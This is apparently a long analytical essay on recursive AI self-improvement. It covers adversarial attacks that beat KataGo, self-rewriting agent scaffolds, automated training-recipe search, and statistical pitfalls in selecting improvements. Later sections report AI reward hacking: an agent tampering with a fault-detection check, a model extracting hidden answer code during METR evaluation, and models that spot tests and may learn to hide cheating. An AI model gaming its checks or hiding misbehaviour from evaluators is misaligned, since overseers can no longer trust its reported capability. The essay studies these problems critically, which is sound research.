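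When the network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in this activity, written as another list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They compared a line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with inferior lines it had rejected, then computed the simplest list that consistently gave the chosen line a score at least as high as the rejected ones. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the comparison.

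The researchers then tested each candidate concept by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checking whether that version chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. A comparison with positions from human games removed 27.1 percent of the remainder because they did not seem new. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would be left. The other 983 were not necessarily beyond human understanding, since many candidates were already familiar or applied to only one position.

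Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Three had Elo ratings (the standard measure of playing strength) between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth's was between 2600 and 2700. Each player attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players' scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44.

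The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per phase for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. All four players improved, but the study had few players and puzzles, the later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines.

The players' comments give a better idea of what they learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 to provoke the opponent into pushing a pawn, then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3, the natural move. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the detour clever and explained how the pushed pawn became a weakness. This player had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles for the concept, and found two in the four new ones. With another concept, which involved giving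 up material for space, a player chose AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

So people can recover some of what a superhuman system has learned. In this case it took six years from AlphaZero's first publication, a new method, and some of the world's best chess players. Even then, they had learned a few of AlphaZero's ideas but not how the whole network chooses its moves. Comprehension, as used here, requires being able to predict where AlphaZero would fail, and these lessons would not help anyone do that.

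### A weakness that self-play missed

The gap became obvious in Go. KataGo is a free program that learns much as AlphaZero does and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network to see what it would do in any position, but could not read its weights.

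The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers added a rule about when KataGo could pass, this attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

A second attacker, trained against the repaired version, found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo already plays far beyond human strength, but the attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on good home computers, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

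Training the attacker took 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, but the attacker was not a strong Go player, and human amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a huge advantage. People had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

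KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attack stopped working almost entirely, but Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further and it started winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program with a different network design, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's design had caused the problem. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker won with some form of the ring trick. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

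| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some practice on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, further practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

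The defences made attacks harder. Another attacker won 81 percent of its games against the nine-round version at 512 simulations, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Every defended program still lost to some new attacker, though, and the practice on rings gave no protection against an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then prevented it from recapturing. The attacker using this trick won 91 percent of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations.

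Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program whose only opponent is a copy of itself learns little about positions that the copy never creates. The weakness did not appear in ordinary games because the same network played both sides. Someone who understood how KataGo judges whether a group of stones is safe might have predicted the failure. Wang and colleagues later found a few internal signals that behave differently when a ring is present, which hints at the cause but does not yet explain it.

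KataGo remains superhuman against opponents who play normal Go. The attacks show that a system can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that a beginner could learn to avoid. They also show that a training loop can expose such mistakes without anyone understanding the network, since the attacking programs were trained in almost the same way as KataGo.

### Why the loop worked, and what AI research has in common with Go

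Silver and colleagues list perfect knowledge of the game's rules among the few things they gave AlphaZero, and its search used those rules to work out the position after any sequence of moves. AI research has no equivalent for its most important steps, because there are no rules from which a search program could work out what a model will be able to do after a change to its training recipe.

AlphaZero's trials were also fast. It could run 800 simulations of a chess position in about 40 milliseconds. If each of its 44 million training games had taken an hour, as a small machine-learning experiment might, 5,000 machines working in parallel would have needed a year. A system with some idea of which changes were likely to help would need far fewer trials. Some research tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster, can also be tested in seconds, but changes to a training recipe take longer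 to test.

A win at Go or chess is also hard to fake, because the rules alone decide it. Parts of AI research have comparably clear results. A program gives the right output or it doesn't, and anyone can measure a model's error on text outside its training data. No result is as clear for whether a system has become better at nearly all cognitive work, or at AI research as a whole. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* likens self-improving AI to AlphaGo Zero, but adds that AI systems still relied on humans to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes were real progress.

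Even an exact result can measure the wrong thing. A win shows that a player can beat that opponent, but it is only indirect evidence that the player can beat others. The attackers against KataGo won their games, and would easily have passed a test of Go skill that consisted of beating KataGo.

Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always about equally strong. Wang and colleagues explain that an untrained network loses almost every game against a strong program, which makes it hard to learn from the results. They had to start their attackers against weak versions of KataGo and increase the difficulty step by step. Self-play does this automatically, but in AI research somebody has to keep producing problems hard enough to separate a better system from a worse one but not so hard that both fail.

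Another difference is that AlphaZero's loop improved its play but not its learning algorithm. Better play produced better training games, but people still had to improve the algorithm. Wang and colleagues credit KataGo's changes to the training method and network design with making it several orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier programs of the same type. Under premise 3, AI would have to find improvements of that kind too.

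## Experiments in which AI improves AI

In a growing number of experiments, language models help improve the AI system itself, which only people did in AlphaZero's case. Researchers have let the models change training recipes, scaffolds and the code that runs on the chips.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a short program that lets it run commands and edit files. The model's weights stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from the program around it. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. This agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy then attempts programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit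 code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The researchers ran 80 iterations on each of two tests. On SWE-bench, where an agent has to fix described problems in existing Python projects, the share of solved tasks rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The rise on SWE-bench is too large to be explained by luck. If the original agent and its 80 offspring all had a true success rate of 20 percent, and each tried 60 tasks, the best score among them would on average be about 32 percent, not 50.

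Two variants of the system did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and the gains soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, so a bad change made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and the simple five-line loop would have deleted both.

Programmers can read every change this system made. Some agents gained an editing tool that can show selected lines of a file and replace a particular piece of text, whereas the old tool handled only whole files. Others began to attempt a task several times and use another call to a language model to choose the best attempt. People can easily see why such changes might help. This counts against the argument about opaque systems, because the improvements were in a part of the system that people can understand.

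Predicting how much the changes would help is harder. The researchers tested the scaffold they had evolved on SWE-bench with two other models and compared it with the original scaffold. The score rose from 19 to 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only from 23 to 33 percent with o3-mini. Since the scaffold was the same, the difference must come from how each model works with it, which nobody can find out by reading the scaffold.

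The changes carried over to other tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 20 to 24.5 percent. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and its best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent designed by people, but not the best commercial ones.

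*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a later extension of the idea, Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task. A more ambitious extension concerns the part of the Darwin Gödel Machine that tells an agent what to improve next, which people wrote by hand and the system cannot change. The system also relies on editing an agent being a coding task, so an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

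In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes into one program that could rewrite both. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. Accuracy on new papers rose from 0 to 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for an existing reviewer program designed by people. This rise overstates the improvement, because the original agent scored zero only by answering in the wrong format, and random guessing would get half the answers right. On a second task, designing the reward that trains a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.37, slightly better than the 0.35 of a standard reward.

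The researchers then tested whether the part that makes changes had improved. They took it from these runs, froze it, and had it build programs that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a task it had not seen before. The original version typically produced no gains in 50 attempts, while the evolved versions produced substantial gains. People could again read what the evolved versions had acquired, such as a memory of earlier attempts and a record of how each one performed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues add that their results come from fixed tests and frozen models, and do not establish improvement that speeds itself up.

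Other scaffold results are less encouraging. *Dalek* (2026) describes STOP, an earlier system in which a program that improves other programs is also given its own code to improve. Average performance rose from round to round when GPT-4 did the editing, but fell with weaker models. This kind of loop seems to improve itself only when the model doing the editing is capable enough, and otherwise to make itself worse.

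*Dalek* also cites a comparison between automatic scaffold improvement and the much simpler method of spending more computing power on each task. With equal budgets, the improved scaffolds did not consistently perform better, and their gains carried over to new tasks only to a limited extent. Some of the progress in these experiments may therefore come from the computing power the loop used, and a plain search might have achieved as much.

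### Faster code for training AI

Low-level code tells chips how to carry out a network's arithmetic. It suits an improvement loop because a computer can quickly check whether a new version gives the right answers and measure how long it takes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on such problems. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model alters some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator scores the results. The best correct programs then join the collection the model draws from. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system also preserves some variety among programs, such as in their length and complexity, which makes it less likely to get stuck on one design.

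The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, chip circuits and code for matrix multiplication among the things AlphaEvolve has worked on. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work of training a neural network, so faster code for it can shorten training. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one such routine 23 percent faster, which cut the training time of Gemini, the model family it runs on, by about 1 percent. This is a case of AI helping to build its successor, but the gain is small. If each round saved another 1 percent, halving the training time would take 69 rounds.

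Engineers can read the new routine and compare its output with that of the old one. A faster routine that gives the same results does not change the trained network's behaviour, apart from rounding errors, or how well people understand the network.

AlphaEvolve also needs people to write the task description, supply a first program, and usually provide the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months refining such specifications because they kept discovering hidden constraints that valid solutions had to satisfy. AI did the proposing and testing here, as premise 3 describes, but working out what to test still took a great deal of expert time.

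Anthropic tracks its models with a similar task, in which a model must speed up code that trains a small AI model. The company reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The size of a speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, and untuned code leaves far more room for improvement than code a company already uses for its largest models. The result therefore shows that Anthropic's models have become much better at this type of work, but not that the company can train them 52 times faster.

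### Changes to the training recipe

Changing a model's training recipe can affect what the model can do, as well as how quickly it trains. In Autoresearch, a 2026 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly edits the training code for small models, and a fixed measure of the training result or its efficiency determines whether each change counts as an improvement. Each experiment lasts five minutes, so one machine could run the 3,500 trials from the earlier example in about twelve days. In that example, 3,500 trials were enough to double performance with a 2 percent success rate.

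*EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent that had to train Gemma, a small open model, to answer GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The first version it trained scored zero on a sample of 20 questions because it copied the instructions instead of giving an answer. The agent diagnosed the problem and changed the format of the training examples, and the final version scored 30.13 percent, with a standard error of 2.17 points. Guessing among four options would score 25 percent, so most of the improvement came from getting the model to answer at all, and anyone who reads the agent's steps can see how that happened.

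*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) ran a loop on a model with 30 billion weights, while earlier public demonstrations mostly used models with about 124 million. The test was a public competition in which participants adapt the same NVIDIA model to solve logic puzzles.

People prepared a working training set-up, which the loop could copy but not overwrite. In each round, eight identical agents each worked on their own copy. One ran the set-up unchanged to show how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven tried different kinds of change, such as a new mix of training data. The agents wrote code, launched training runs, fixed errors and evaluated the results. Another agent then summarised what all eight had found, and a different one rewrote the instructions for the next round.

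| Round | Main approach | Internal score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recipe written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Better basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining changes and measuring noise | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raising the internal score, especially on equation puzzles | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Rebalancing the types of puzzle | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the loop's entry ranked 8th among about 4,000. At first, the internal score predicted the competition score well. In round 3, the agents raised the internal score to a record, partly by training the model on equation puzzles, its apparent weak point, but the competition score barely changed. When they reduced the weight of these puzzles, the model got worse at them on the internal test, but its competition score did not fall. The agents' instructions for round 4 were to look for changes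 that might lower the internal score while raising the competition score.

Shi and colleagues regard this change of direction as a discovery by the loop, and as more important than the final ranking. But people had helped bring it about by writing fixed rules that instructed the system to treat the competition score as authoritative and to pay attention to the gap between the two scores. Because the competition score also guided the search, it is not a fully independent measure of the final model. Shi and colleagues ran only one such campaign, with one model and one competition. They have since applied the system to models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but had no human results for comparison.

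The argument about opaque systems applies more directly here than to scaffolds. Anyone can read that the new recipe contains fewer equation puzzles, and Shi and colleagues can say that these puzzles were not what was holding the model back, but they do not explain how the new mix changed the model's 30 billion weights.

The experiment gives only limited support to premise 4, that gains accumulate and help to find further gains. Findings and good settings were passed between rounds in writing, but every round started from the same original set-up, and none continued training an earlier winner. Shi and colleagues had first tried a team of specialised agents that built on each other's unfinished work, as human researchers do. That failed, partly, they say, because accidental variation accumulated along with the intended changes, so nobody could tell which recipe was better.

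Large models also limit the number of trials. The four rounds, with eight agents each, produced 32 candidates over several weeks, including the unchanged recipes. Thompson's circuit took about 250,000 tests in a similar time. The agents also were not improving themselves, since the model they trained did not carry out the next round of research.

### Research questions that come without a score

All the systems described so far were trying to raise a numerical score, but much of AI research consists of deciding which questions to ask and what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of open-ended work by giving them the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each paper, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six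 days, $3,000 of access to the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions, and their first ideas were close to those of the human researchers. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results, and presented those results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. They also asked AI reviewers for criticism, and these reviewers identified many of the faults the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of changing the research.

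A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold failed in nearly all the same ways, so one model's quirks are unlikely to explain the result. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

Some AI-written papers have passed ordinary peer review. For example, one of three manuscripts from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold of a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues do not consider passing peer review strong evidence. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

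These failures are a problem for premise 3 if improving AI requires new research directions. An improvement loop that relies on small changes needs much less judgment, and the agents could already do the engineering it involves. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to incremental changes, so such a loop might make substantial progress without the skills these agents lacked. It would probably stall once the small changes ran out and someone had to recognise that the whole approach was wrong.

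### Whether the improver itself gets better

In the experiments above, the model that made the changes kept the same weights throughout. Other researchers change a model's weights by training it on its own output. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) mentions systems that learn from their own explanations that led to correct answers, and others that learn from their own judgments of their work. But such training can fail to improve the model. In one self-play study the paper cites, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the model's accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

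In a September 2026 preprint, scientists in China proposed a scale for self-improving systems. The preprint is about "the last AI built by humans", meaning an AI able to create its own successors. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the scale has five levels, and humans still lead most of the development at the lower ones. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes what appears to be the same scale, which runs from carrying out improvements to improving the process of improvement itself. The study claims only the first three levels for its robot-skill system. A high level on such a scale does not establish that a system improves much. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes a system's autonomy from the strength of the evidence for its improvement.

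To assess how strong the evidence is, Chen and colleagues searched for preprints up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract mentions recursive self-improvement or a close variant of the phrase. They found 114 studies that had run and evaluated an improvement loop. Ninety of these describe their own system as recursive self-improvement, and 26 of the 90 claim that the improver itself became better.

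It is hard to test whether later AI improvers are better than earlier ones, because the improver and the system it works on usually change together. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two systems, A and B, that have the same score, although any improver would add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If the early improver works on A and the later one on B, the later one looks far better even though the two are equally good. To compare the improvers fairly, researchers have to give both the same starting system and budget.

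Only 4 of the 26 studies compared an earlier improver with a later one. In one of them, MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a system, and the updated improver added 7.2 points to an identical copy. In another, a first-generation model's successor was the better improver. The later improver also did better in a third study, and STOP, the fourth, had mixed results. Chen and colleagues also mention AIDE², in which one agent rewrites the scaffold of another that does AI research. Its developers describe their own comparison of improvers as inconclusive.

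The comparison in *Darwin Gödel Machine* between self-modifying agents and a fixed original does not meet this standard, because the two versions of the system soon work on different programs. Chen and colleagues also excluded the transfer experiment in *Hyperagents*, because the part that solves tasks moved to the new problem together with the part that makes changes. In a November 2026 version of that paper, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at least partly answer this objection by reporting that the part that makes changes accounts for nearly all of the benefit.

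Few researchers check whether a loop would work a second time. Only 20 of the 90 studies ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results with measures other than the loop's own development scores. An AI assistant did the first round of classification for the census and made a fair number of mistakes, but the share of studies with such repeats was even lower in a random sample that people checked.

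A few studies follow the improver over more iterations. One compared the improvers from three successive iterations, and another compared those from rounds 0 to 4. Each study gave its improvers the same starting point. The later improvers did better, but neither study stated that the budgets were equal.

None of the 26 studies shows a model whose weights change over many rounds, with each generation better than the last at improving models under equal conditions. The census could have missed work that does not use the phrase, and companies may have unpublished results. Conitzer assumes that more capable AI is already working on the problem inside these companies, with far more resources than outsiders have. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. That claim describes a single step, from a larger model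 to a smaller one.

A proper test with large models would be expensive. Researchers would need 15 training campaigns to compare five generations of improver, with three runs each from the same starting model. The campaign in *A-Evolve-Training* took several weeks.

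## What the tests that select improvements can miss

When nobody understands why a change works, only the test can separate real improvements from apparent ones. Someone who understood the change could distrust a high score if they saw no reason for it. The self-improvement loop selects changes using only the score, which always depends partly on luck.

### How a loop selects lucky scores

Suppose a test has 500 tasks, and a system either passes or fails each one. These tasks are a sample of the problems people care about, and a different 500 would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one:

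SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of tasks the system passes and *n* is the number of tasks. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 500, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. A system that would pass half of all such tasks will therefore score between 47.8 and 52.2 percent about two-thirds of the time.

Suppose the loop tries 100 changes that affect which tasks the system happens to solve but make it no better overall. As Chen and colleagues explain, the highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.51 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will look about 5.6 points better than it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If the loop instead tries the changes in turn and keeps each one that beats the current best score, it will accept about four of the 100. With 1,000 useless changes it will accept six or seven, and its log will look like steady progress.

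Small real gains are hard to detect for the same reason. If two versions take separate tests of *n* tasks each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). When *p* is 0.5, a true gain of 1 point equals two standard errors only if each version takes *n* = 0.5 / 0.005² = 20,000 tasks. Even then, the measured gain would reach two standard errors only half the time, because chance lowers it as often as it raises it. The earlier example of a loop that doubles performance through 70 changes worth 1 percent each assumed a perfect test. A test with 500 tasks could not reliably detect such changes individually.

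Chess programmers have the same problem. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, reports one programmer's estimate that it takes more than 10,000 games to confirm that a new version of a chess program is 1 percent better. Playing that many games took a home computer about a day at the time.

### Paired tests and fresh retests

A paired test, in which both versions attempt the same tasks, needs fewer tasks. Only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison. If the results differ on a share *d* of the *n* tasks, the standard error of a small difference is about √(*d* / *n*). When they differ on 10 percent of tasks, detecting a 1-point gain takes 4,000 tasks instead of 20,000.

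Models also give different answers when they attempt the same task twice, so averaging several attempts removes more of the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. Two typical models have to differ by about 11 points before an unpaired comparison can tell them apart. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

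Pairing reduces the winner's curse but doesn't remove it. In the 10 percent case, the best of 100 useless changes would still look about 3.5 points better. Testing the winner and the original again on fresh tasks corrects for this, because the winner's earlier luck gives it no advantage there. With 100 versions, this adds only about 2 percent to the amount of testing. But the tasks have to be new each time, because a loop that uses the retest to choose between versions starts selecting for luck on those tasks too.

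Chen and colleagues found that 60 percent of the 90 studies in their census evaluated the result on tasks not used for selection. In the random sample that people checked, the share was 45 percent. Only 17 of the 90 used an acceptance rule that took noise into account. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which an agent tests its edits in pairs and the system reports any difference within two standard errors to the agent as noise.

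In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much this matters in practice. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, keeping the best of four rewrites if it beat the current version on a set of selection tasks. They then tested the resulting instructions on 600 other tasks. In their main experiment, the loops' final scores on the selection tasks were 13 to 20 points higher than on the other tasks when there were 16 selection tasks, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. The table shows average results for a newer model that started from a competent instruction.

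| Task | Selection tasks | Gain the loop recorded | Gain on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Classifying questions | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Classifying bank customers' requests | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Classifying bank customers' requests | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

A fresh retest on 64 tasks added about a tenth to the resources used by a 16-task loop and removed the average bias. A single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, an error as large as many real gains.

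An alternative is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a rule that works like a bet. The loop starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half of what it has on the new version at each task that only one of the two versions gets right. Its money grows by half if the new version is right and shrinks by half if the old one is. The loop accepts the change when it has 20 units, which takes at least eight wins. If the change is no improvement, the bet is at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 percent.

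In ZayxShawn's experiments with no real improvement to find, the ordinary rule accepted between 13 and 21 useless or harmful changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. The betting rule accepted almost none. Hu and Tang tested other strict rules, which did no better than the ordinary rule over whole runs. One missed 7 to 12 points of real improvement on the question task. A strict rule works well when the improvements are large or absent, but it rejects many small improvements that a loop might need.

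### When the higher score comes from a flaw in the test

Retesting on new tasks can reveal when a high score was luck, but not when the system exploited a flaw in the grading, because the same trick works on the new tasks. Raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. It is closely related to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

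Selection alone can produce both real improvements and changes that exploit flaws in the test. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed changes each make a system 1 point better, and 2 others exploit flaws worth 10 points each. A loop that keeps all 22 records a gain of 40 points, of which only 20 are real. A loop that keeps only the highest-scoring change keeps an exploit. This can happen even if the system proposing the changes doesn't intend to cheat. A better proposer will find more improvements and more exploits, and if real improvements become scarcer while the flaws remain, exploits will make up a growing share of the changes the loop keeps.

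This happened in an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system that rewrites its own scaffold. One agent raised its score by tampering with a check that was supposed to detect a fault, without fixing the fault. People could discover this by reading the agent's code, but they could not have done so if the trick had been in a network's weights.

Cheating can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure,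 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The 95 percent confidence interval was 5 to 40 hours for the first estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the second.

METR considers none of these figures robust, and other evidence persuaded it that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. An unattended loop that did not detect the cheating would have used the highest figure. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

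People can inspect suspicious results. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), the self-improving research agent must leave a change for a person to review if it raises the agent's score by more than 0.3. Such a limit catches large exploits but misses a series of small ones.

If developers reject every version they catch cheating, they select for versions that cheat less, but also for versions that hide it better. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol was fairly easy to see, and would be more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection. According to a summary in METR's *Notes* from November 2026, recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because something about the situation looks fake. Good behaviour on a test the model can recognise is therefore weak evidence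 of how it behaves elsewhere.

### What automatic tests leave out

Even a test that nobody games covers only part of what people want. On SWE-bench, the programming test on which the Darwin Gödel Machine improved, a program checks solutions by running tests. In a real software project, maintainers also decide whether to accept a change. In another study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic test, even after METR adjusted for their also rejecting about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had once accepted.

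Some of the rejected code was only untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem. METR does not think this shows a fundamental limit on the models' abilities, since they had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. There was also weak evidence that scores on the automatic test were rising faster than the maintainers' rate of acceptance. One would expect this if developers improve models mainly on what a program can check.

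Long tasks are another gap in these tests. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's time-horizon test take a person 16 hours or more. A self-improvement loop needs tasks that the current version sometimes fails, and such tasks take longer to write and run as the system improves.

People may also be unable to judge work that is better than their own. A club player watching two superhuman chess programs cannot tell which one chose the better move, but can see who wins. When two systems propose different plans for a decade of research, there is no such result to show which plan is better. Turchin points out that tests have mostly used problems whose difficulty people already know, and that a system beyond human ability would run out of them. He suggests that copies of the system could compete against each other, as in self-play. But the Go program KataGo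 became superhuman through self-play and still had a weakness that amateurs could learn to exploit.

### Checking an answer without being able to produce it

A judge can sometimes be less capable than the system it judges, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but confirming that 83 times 97 is correct takes only a moment. It is also easy to check whether code runs faster, whoever wrote it. When checking is much easier than producing, a test that people fully understand can select work that is beyond them.

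Formal proof checking is the most rigorous of these tests, because a computer can confirm every step of a proof written in a precise language, even if no human could have found the proof. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, which is hard for "this program is secure" and harder for "this model is a good researcher". For most cognitive work, nobody has a formal statement to prove.

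Developers often use AI models as judges. In 34 of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined, a model or the system itself supplied at least part of the score that guided the improvement loop. Earlier work they cite found that AI judges favour longer answers, answers shown in a particular position and answers they wrote themselves. A loop that relies on such a judge will select for changes that satisfy these preferences, just as it will select for changes that exploit any other flaw in a test.

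A second AI judge helps only if it does not share the first judge's errors. Suppose a system learns to write answers that the first judge overrates by 8 points. A second judge that is half as susceptible will still overrate them by 4 points. In the self-play study that Chen and colleagues cite, accuracy did not improve, and judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers as the model's own judge. A judge can also change along with the system. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system modified its own grader, rubric or tests, and 8 of these reported no fixed outside standard for the modifications.

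A model can also learn from its own judgments by generating many answers, picking the best ones and training on them. This works only as long as the model is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. According to a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, cited by ZayxShawn, the size of the gap between these two abilities governs such self-improvement, which ends when the gap closes. ZayxShawn also mentions other 2025 research which found that models trained in loops with no external reference learned to game their own reward and then collapsed.

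Without any selection, a model trained on its own outputs tends to get worse. Successive models can lose variety even if each one reproduces its training data accurately on average. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 examples, one of which shows a rare but correct way to solve a problem. It then generates 1,000 new examples with the same frequencies on average, and its successor trains only on those. The chance that the rare method is missing from the new examples is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Once it is missing, later generations cannot learn it from their predecessors. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84 percent.

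Fresh data or an outside check can prevent this. AlphaZero trained only on its own games, but the rules determined who had won, so each game gave the network new information. Developers use a similar check in mathematics and programming when they keep only the solutions that pass a reliable test. The solutions can still become less varied, because a method that rarely passes early on may disappear before it becomes useful.

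### Whether bad tests stop the loop

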